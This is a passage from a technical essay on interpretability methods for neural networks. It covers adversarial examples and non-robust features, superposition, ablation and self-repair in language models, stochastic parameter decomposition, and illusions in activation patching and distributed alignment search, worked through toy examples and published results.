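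Nakkiran's other objection, to the definition of a non-robust feature, is harder to dismiss. As in the loan example, one can multiply a quantity that is 0 in every natural image by 1,000 and add it to the shape feature. The sum meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, although it is fragile only in a direction in which natural images never vary. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations, which Goh (2019) discusses in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. But they point out that their relabelling experiment rules these combinations out as the explanation, because a network that learned to use the added quantity would gain nothing on ordinary images, where it is always 0. The experiment therefore separates use from mere sensitivity better than the definition does.

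### Doing without the vulnerable directions

Removing a classifier's vulnerable directions from its input images is a more direct way to test whether it uses them. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, identified the directions in image space along which the boundaries between classes curve most sharply, averaged over many images. They then kept only the components of natural images along a chosen set of directions. Keeping a fairly small number of the most curved directions often preserved most of the classifier's accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little.

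The directions that mattered most for accuracy were largely the ones most vulnerable to attack. Adversarial perturbations from several standard methods lay mostly in these directions, and attacks confined to other directions needed much larger changes to succeed.

Discarding some of these directions therefore lowers accuracy and doesn't remove the weakness. Shrinking photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again lowered one network's accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. Perturbations made for the full-sized images then worked only 42% of the time, down from 100%. But perturbations with ten times the magnitude, still only about 1.5% of the image's, worked 88% of the time.

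This doesn't really contradict Stutz and colleagues. Images across a dataset vary a great deal along a direction that separates frogs from deer, even if that direction leads straight off the surface formed by pictures of one particular deer. The more serious limitation is that Jetley and colleagues looked for directions shared by many images. A weakness specific to one image would barely show up in an average over many, so their result doesn't rule out the kind of weakness Nakkiran found.

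Newer experiments on medical images tested how useful the fragile patterns are. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five datasets, assigning the new classes at random. On tissue images, the network trained on relabelled data was 59% accurate, against 11% for guessing. They also used adversarial training, which includes perturbed images in training and so discourages reliance on non-robust features. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 percentage points across the datasets.

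The ranking usually reversed on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. On retinal scans, accuracy was 28% after ordinary training and 61% after adversarial training. A feature can therefore help on one distribution and hurt on another, and the model causally uses it in both cases. It can hurt even on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports a set of ordinary test images on which adversarially trained models do better than standard ones.

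### Perturbing many features at once

Work since 2025 has looked for the cause inside the network, in the overlaps between features in superposition. If feature i has activation a_i and unit vector v_i, the reading of feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i ⟨v_i, v_j⟩, summed over all i other than j.

Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with 400 other features and −0.1 with another 400. If a natural input fully activates four of these 800 features, their effects on the target's reading partly cancel and typically come to about 0.2. An adversary can instead raise each of the first 400 by just 0.05, which adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2 to the reading. This change has length 0.05 × √400 = 1, and a change of the same length to the target feature itself would add only 1.

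Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea in small networks that passed evidence for many classes through a few dimensions. A search found perturbations that closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

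The results were more mixed in vision transformers trained to classify images. In one example, a perturbation that made a truck pass for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. Across images from ten classes, the predicted and actual effects on these other classes had a correlation of 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version was also much less accurate. When the number of dimensions was not limited, a stronger penalty on large weights made the networks use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is the only cause.

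Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a full-sized image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly by how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations. Strongly perturbed images activated an average of 351 autoencoder features in the classifier's last stage, compared with 126 for clean images. That fits their account, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might need more features to describe any unusual activation.

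The two accounts are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent. The abandoned features had overlapped with other features more than the kept ones did.

Superposition makes it harder to say whether a network uses an adversarial direction. In the example with 800 features, the network may use every feature on natural inputs, but natural inputs never raise 400 of them slightly at the same time. The network then never uses the adversarial direction as a whole on natural inputs, even though it uses every feature in that direction.

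### Deciding a particular case

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, classify individual perturbations by their effect on other networks. They run the image, before and after the perturbation, through four networks trained in the same way as the target but from different random starting weights. They measure how far the four networks' average output moves and divide this by the typical difference in output between natural images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation moved the average output about as far as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation fooled only the target network, and they call such cases adversarial bugs.

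The table shows the percentage of successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. Its last column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that can change slightly while the loss stays low.

| Largest change to any colour value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
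| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the perturbations that succeeded under the tightest limit were bugs, but almost none of those that succeeded at 8/255 were. So the directions in which a network is easiest to fool often don't carry shared, predictive features. This helps explain how Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran could both be right. Crawford and colleagues reproduced both results.

Training also affects the two weaknesses differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many bugs, but the average size of perturbation needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

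A high score does not prove that the target network uses a feature, because networks whose features overlap in similar ways can share a weakness that natural images never trigger. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the share of perturbations that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data led the networks to arrange their features in the same way. A low score can also mislead, because the target network may rely on a pattern that the other four did not learn.

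An adversarial perturbation shows that the output depends on one particular change to one particular image. It reliably shows what an adversary could exploit, but it doesn't by itself show whether similar changes ever occur among natural images. Finding out requires examining the target network's internal features on natural images, rather than the pixels. For example, some background pixels in handwritten digits are always blank, but changing them might still activate an internal feature that real digits regularly activate.

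Replacing the value of the internal feature that the perturbation moves with values from other natural images therefore shows whether the network uses that feature. Whatever normally varies with the feature has to be replaced too. Suppose the perturbation raises a feature from 0 to 3 and changes the answer from "cat" to "dog". If natural images of dogs also have values around 3, and giving the cat image such a value changes the answer, the network uses the feature to tell cats from dogs. If the feature never exceeds 0.1 in natural images, and swapping values within that range changes nothing, the perturbation has exploited a sensitivity that the network doesn't use in its ordinary answers.

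## Removing parts of a network: ablation, backups and joint causes

Adversarial search looks for the changes to which a network is most sensitive, while ablation removes a part that the network runs and measures the effect. Unlike a derivative, ablation involves a finite change. In the three-variable example, setting variables to zero revealed the effect of the saturated one and showed no effect for the unexercised one.

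But the result depends on what the researcher replaces the part with, and on whether other parts of the network can perform the same function.

### Choosing a replacement

Later layers need some value from the missing part, so every ablation is really a replacement.

| Replacement | Question | How it can create an unnatural state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What does the part add, compared with adding nothing? | The part may never be silent on natural inputs. |
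| Its mean over many inputs | What does its variation add to its average? | The part may never take its average value. |
| Its value on a random other input (resampling) | How much does it matter that the value belongs to this input? | The value is natural, but it may contradict what the other parts carry. |
| Its value on a matched input (counterfactual) | How much does the difference between the two inputs matter? | Contradictions are fewer, but someone has to construct the pairs. |

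Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats Neel Nanda's example of the problem with mean ablation. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean is the circle's centre, a value the activations never take.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing part of a network can do damage. The replacement deletes information about the input, and it can also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures what the part was contributing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. Every constant deletes the same information about the input, so any additional damage from using zero or the mean must come from spoofing.

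In a test on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, replacing the output of the median attention head or feed-forward block with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as resampling it and 33% as much as using its mean. So most of the damage that the standard methods measured did not come from lost information. This is one model and one task, but the gap is large enough that I wouldn't treat the size of an ablation effect as the size of a part's contribution without knowing what replaced its output.

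The best constant needn't be a value the variable naturally takes either. In the three-variable example, the saturated variable is 0 or 3, equally often, and adds 0 or 2 to the output. The best constant under squared error is 0.5, which adds 1 and is always off by 1. Its average squared error is therefore 1, which equals the variance the variable contributes to the output. Replacing the variable with zero, its mean or a resampled value gives an output that is off by 2 half the time, for an average squared error of 2.

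### Do selective neurons matter?

Early work on ablation in deep networks asked whether neurons that respond to one class of image are the ones a classifier relies on. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. They then set units to zero. (Setting them to their means did more damage in these networks, perhaps because a unit that detects something rare is normally silent.)

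Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Its rank correlation with the damage from ablation was 0.095 in a network that classified handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might be harmful and that studying them could be misleading. They also found that networks that had memorised random labels broke down after fewer ablations than networks that had learned real patterns.

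In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. In a network that recognised 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. A 15-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.04 points. A unit's selectivity did predict how much accuracy fell on the class most affected by its removal.

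Redundancy could also explain the weak effects. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) notes that if several units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that when Amjad and colleagues removed many units together in 2018, their results suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training instead of ablating units. On CIFAR-10 they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. On another set of images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. So networks don't need to learn selective units to classify images well. But a network that has learned them may still use them, and the bedroom result is good evidence that one network did.

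### Two causes, each enough alone

The pair of features that saturate an output together, min(p + q, 1), shows how redundancy defeats single ablations. Write it as

y = min(a + b, 1),

where a and b are now the outputs of two components, both equal to 1. Both gradients are zero and removing either component changes nothing, but removing both lowers y from 1 to 0. A better replacement value doesn't help, since y stays at 1 for any value of a from 0 upwards as long as b is still 1. The failure comes from testing the components one at a time.

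Partial overlap is less of a problem. If a and b are both 0.7, the gradients are still zero, but removing either component now lowers y by 0.3. The two separate effects add up to 0.6, while removing both components lowers y by 1, so single ablations find both causes here but understate their combined effect.

### Networks that compensate

In the example, b does the same thing whether or not a is present. But in a language model, later parts take the outputs of earlier parts as input, so removing an earlier part can change how later parts behave.

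McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer if everything after it stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and the later layers are recomputed.

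For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of their input. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle layer had added 2 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

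Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that increased its own contribution, which the researchers called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less when earlier layers had raised it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts off, caused such compensation, but this model was trained without it.

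In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models running on ordinary text from the training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair across several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

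Possibly 30% of the self-repair involved no other component at all. Before producing logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. If no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

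Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's direct effect.

This side effect depends on what replaces the ablated output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, S/S′ was above 1 on every token with zero ablation, on 99% of tokens with mean ablation and on 91% with resampling. Holding S fixed during an ablation removes the side effect.

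The compensation in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit also has several sources. The main heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output. When they are removed, some backup heads increase their support for the name, and two "negative" heads, which normally lower the logits of names the model is about to repeat, lower them less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to those two negative heads. They aren't backups in any useful sense, because they normally lower the right name's logit.

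### Mueller's argument

Mueller argues that these cases predictably bias interpretability research towards circuits that leave out parts that matter. A method that changes one component at a time tests whether the output would have differed without that component. It therefore misses causes that are each sufficient alone, which is the overdetermination that philosophers had already found troublesome. It also misses backups that act only after the main component fails.

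The other half of the argument concerns chains of causes. It is natural to assume that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. In a standard counterexample, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Write A = 1 if the boulder rolls, B = 1 if the hiker ducks and C = 1 if the hiker survives. Then

B = A and C = 1 − A(1 − B).

If the boulder rolls, the hiker survives only by ducking, and the hiker ducks only if the boulder rolls. But the hiker also survives if there is no boulder (C = 1 in both cases), so survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

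Dependence is transitive if every path from A to C goes through B and A can give B each of its possible values. Mueller thinks single neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions because a network has so many parallel paths. The whole residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck that all paths go through, but it is hard to interpret as a single variable.

A circuit that includes only components with a measurable effect on the output may therefore leave out the steps that built an important feature. In Mueller's example, Pythia-70M continues a numbered list with the next number. An earlier study had traced this behavior to a feature in the fourth attention layer but found nothing feeding into it. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences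 of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

A network may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then keep missing causes that involve those kinds. This would weaken one reply to Mueller, that missing a few causes is acceptable in such large systems, because the omissions would not be random.

One could also reply that networks are continuous, so a redundant cause usually has some effect alone, as when a and b were both 0.7. Mueller answers that researchers then discard effects below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, they would discard both components in that example, although together they produce the whole output.

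I think the continuity reply still limits the argument. Mueller concedes that when several causes in a network produce one effect, they usually add up, so each can be detected on its own. Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The evidence for backups was much better at that time.

One remedy is to remove components in combination, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 10⁴³ sets of all sizes. Mueller suggests using more varied inputs and greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. Researchers can also activate a component on inputs where it is normally inactive, which would reveal the effect of a or b in min(a + b, 1).

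### Removing the main component first

Backups are easier to find than simultaneous causes because the researcher often knows which component the backups are for. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remove a known set of components and then look for others whose ablation has become more damaging. They score each component by the size of its ablation effect with the known set removed, minus the size of that effect with the set present.

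They prove that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component until the main one is gone. For example, let

y = a + (1 − a)b,

again with a and b both equal to 1. The factor 1 − a is zero, so the gradient for b is zero and removing b changes nothing. A component that is always 1 and connects to nothing would have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect. Once a is gone, though, y = b, and removing b lowers y from 1 to 0. The score is therefore 1 for b and 0 for the unconnected component.

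Removing a, b or both from this network gives the same outputs as removing them from min(a + b, 1). In min(a + b, 1), both components fed the sum, but here b adds nothing when a is 1. If b is active on natural inputs only when a is too, then b is a dormant pathway and the network doesn't causally use it. Joint ablation shows that b can produce the output without a, but only measuring what b adds in the intact network shows whether it was already contributing.

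GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit falls between the two. Removing the three name movers lowered the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The direct contribution of the eight known backup heads to this margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so they were already contributing before the ablation. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

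The score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model, a version of attribution patching, did so 67% of the time. The result also depended on which heads were removed. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, which is worse than chance.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The score agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on other prompts and circuits, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the obvious next candidates in only five. Someone also has to supply the main components, so the method can't find two simultaneous causes that both look irrelevant at the start.

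### Importance as tolerance to removal

Another approach is to require that the unimportant parts be removable in every combination. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, apply this to a network's weights. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. On a given input, each piece has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which is the smallest fraction of the piece that has to stay. The method multiplies the piece by

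m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole, and one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. Training adjusts the pieces so that the output stays the same under these random removals. A small network learns to predict each g, with a penalty of gᵖ that pushes importance as low as it can go.

The method's predecessor, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated importance from gradients. It kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring pieces on each input and trained those to reproduce the output. If the gradient estimates were wrong, it trained the wrong pieces. The newer method instead checks importance by removing pieces.

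The difference is clear if we treat the variables in the small examples as the contributions of separate pieces. The saturated variable in the three-variable example has a gradient of zero at 3, but we can shrink it to 1 before the output changes, so its importance is ⅓. The unexercised variable has a gradient of 10 and an importance of 0, because shrinking 0 does nothing. Both importance values improve on the gradients, but importance doesn't measure effect size. If the saturated variable were 1 instead of 3, its importance would be 1, although removing it would still lower the output by the same 2 units.

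For min(a + b, 1), the output is preserved as long as the two importances add up to at least 1. Gradients and single ablations could score both inputs zero, but this method can't. If the penalty's exponent p is above 1, the penalty is smallest when each importance is ½. If p is below 1, it is smallest when one input has all the importance. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a piece can be causally important in their sense even if self-repair would preserve the output after its removal.

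The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some that its predecessor couldn't handle. However, random removal has a weakness when many pieces are redundant. Suppose ten pieces each contribute 1 to a sum that saturates at 1, and all ten are wrongly predicted to have an importance of 0. The output drops only if ten random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, which has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of happening, so training would almost never encounter the mistake.

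Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of permitted removals. The new method split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same loss it had after 12% of its training.

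Removing some combinations of the "unimportant" pieces did change the output. The table shows how far the output distribution moved, measured by KL divergence (0 means no change), as the adversary searched for longer.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some pieces with a predicted importance of 0 were therefore important by the method's own strict definition. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, and one good reason to agree is that a long search over thousands of partial removals can find combinations that put the network in states no natural input produces, just as an adversarial image can. The failures at 160 steps could be real redundancy that the method missed, or sensitivity to states that the model never enters on natural inputs. The adversary can also miss failures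 because it follows gradients. In the example with ten pieces, the output doesn't change until the sum falls below 1, so a search that started above 1 would have no gradient to follow.

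## Swapping learned directions: effects the network does not produce itself

Ablation takes something out of a network. An interchange intervention, another name for activation patching, instead gives part of the network's state on one input, the base, the value it has on a second input, the source. Whole-state patching copies the entire state at the chosen place. To swap a single direction, given by a unit vector v, the researcher sets

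h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v.

The amount of v now matches the source, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was in the base run. The new value comes from a natural input, but it is combined with the rest of another input's state, and someone has to choose v. The swap may therefore not be the most direct test of causal use, though it looks like it.

### Training a direction to change the answer

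Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns v by gradient descent. The researcher first proposes a simple algorithm for the task, with intermediate variables such as whether two objects are equal. The algorithm determines what the answer should be if one variable's value came from the source and everything else from the base. Training then adjusts v, with the network's weights frozen, until swapping along v makes the network give that answer. A variable may need several directions, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn how many.

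The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score on every variable means each intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

Even a perfect alignment score may not establish what a direction represents. The paper that introduced DAS, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), reports perfect alignments for two variables, one recording whether two things were equal and the other whether one word's meaning entails another's. Further analysis showed that the entailment representation broke down into representations of the individual words, while the equality representation did not.

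Training rewards v only for changing the answer. It doesn't check whether the network ordinarily uses v to reach that answer.

### How a swap can open a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network that copies a number to show how swapping learned directions can go wrong. Given the input x, the network's hidden state is x · (1, 0, 1), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1). The output is therefore 0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x.

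The three hidden units are h₁, h₂ and h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries the number. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What the swap replaces | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
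| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone does not change the output, but swapping along their sum, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, has the full effect. The two states differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so they differ by 4/√2 along this direction. Adding that difference along the direction raises both units by 2. The change in h₁ does not affect the output, while the change in h₂ raises it by twice as much, or 4.

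The swap has therefore used natural variation in a unit that does not affect the output to change a unit that never naturally varies. This opens a dormant pathway, a route that could affect the output but is inactive on natural inputs. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the number just as well as h₃ does.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, in which the model has to avoid the repeated name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether that name came first or second, and name-mover heads in later layers read it. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads, contributes little.

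The researchers trained one direction in that block's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averages about 3.5. A 100% fall leaves no preference on average, and a negative fall means the swap strengthened the preference for the correct name.

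| What the swap replaces | Fall in logit difference | Share of answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

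Copying the whole feed-forward activation from the source prompt, which contains everything the block computed about that prompt, slightly helped the model keep its original answer. Copying only one direction within the activation removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. For a direction in the residual stream, removing the part that the name movers don't read made little difference.

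The block's hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. This leaves many possible misleading directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that most feed-forward blocks between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it will contain such a direction. They found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the direction can't depend on anything the block learned.

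In a larger GPT-2 model, they also trained directions that made it answer a factual prompt incorrectly, for example by saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or copied the block's whole activation. They showed that such swaps are closely related to a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, by creating the pathway itself.

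### Illusion or discovery?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as discoveries about how networks represent information.

They argue that the test for an illusion would also reject h₃, the unit that plainly carries the number. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), and the component of h₃ in that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector in the swap formula moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost.

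This argument depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1, but the swap formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. The same happens with (1, 1, 0)/√2, because the part of it that the output reads also lies along (0, 2, 1), so the test can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in the toy network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output weights read 768 directions and the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

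Wu and colleagues also point out that the feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original prompts right. In their own work on a larger model, accuracies of around 85% were common, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure in the original paper by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer. A component that removes half the preference therefore matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone, because three such components together would flip it.

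The deeper disagreement is about cancellation. In the toy network, swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the output from 1 to −3, an effect of −4. The three perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃ have effects of 4, −4 and 4. One could equally well describe the network as computing x − x + x, with the supposedly misleading direction as one of two genuine copies of the input. Wu and colleagues accept that networks can be described in more than one such way.

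Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this too. They agree that rotating the toy network's hidden state makes the misleading direction look meaningful, and that it is hard to define the one true explanation of a network. But they think the block in GPT-2 more likely plays no real part in the task. They argue that strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare, that the misleading direction exists even with random weights, and that it would be surprising if every block between two communicating components took part.

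Their view fits the evidence better, at least for causal use, because the block's natural activation as a whole doesn't move the answer towards the source's, whatever its parts do separately. Anyone who believes the activation contains two meaningful copies that cancel could test this by looking for natural inputs that change only one of them.

### Swaps that produce unnatural states

No input to the toy network produces the swapped state (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent and show that ordinary swaps produce them too.

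Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, and consider the states (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that coordinate swaps are guaranteed to stay within a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

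The proof shows that some swaps leave the set, but not that most do. If the states filled the disc evenly, only about 9% of random swaps would leave it.

Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: DAS, adding the average difference between two conditions, and replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Their measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly how far one set of points has to move on average to match another. For all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural ones than samples of natural states were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this divergence doesn't by itself make the methods' conclusions wrong.

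Divergence from the network's usual activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computations. Suppose a layer uses only the sign of a variable that is usually about 1 for short sentences and 4 for long ones. Giving a long sentence the value 1 creates an unnatural combination, but the layer's output stays the same because both values are positive.

Divergence is more serious when it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a network chooses class A if this score is positive and class B otherwise:

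ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The score rises from 0 to 0.5, so the answer changes to A as intended. But the whole increase comes from the last term, which is 0 on all four natural states and so never helps the network recognise a natural A.

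An edit can also appear to work while changing how the network responds to another variable. In an extended version of this network, the same edit gives the intended answer until a separate context variable passes 0.75. The network then switches to a third class, C, which the context variable never causes at values below 1 without the edit. Testing for such effects would mean trying every context.

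Their remedy is an extra training term. For each swap, they average natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the swapped state is supposed to have. The term penalises both the distance and the angle between the swapped state and this average. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding this penalty to DAS with a small weight reduced divergence and kept the same accuracy.

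In a small artificial task with ten classes, replacing the usual objective with the penalty reduced the distance along the two directions that mattered from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained with the penalty also transferred better to classes they hadn't been trained on. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence correlated with worse transfer. But those runs used three different training objectives, so other differences between the objectives might explain part of the correlation.

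Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't rule it out. Even a small change can matter if it is in a direction the model is sensitive to. The penalty requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which were so scarce in the language-model task that the researchers had to generate them.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

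In GPT-2's residual stream, swapping even the direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful had a larger effect (140.7%) than swapping the whole state (123.6%). In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen and measure how common it is.

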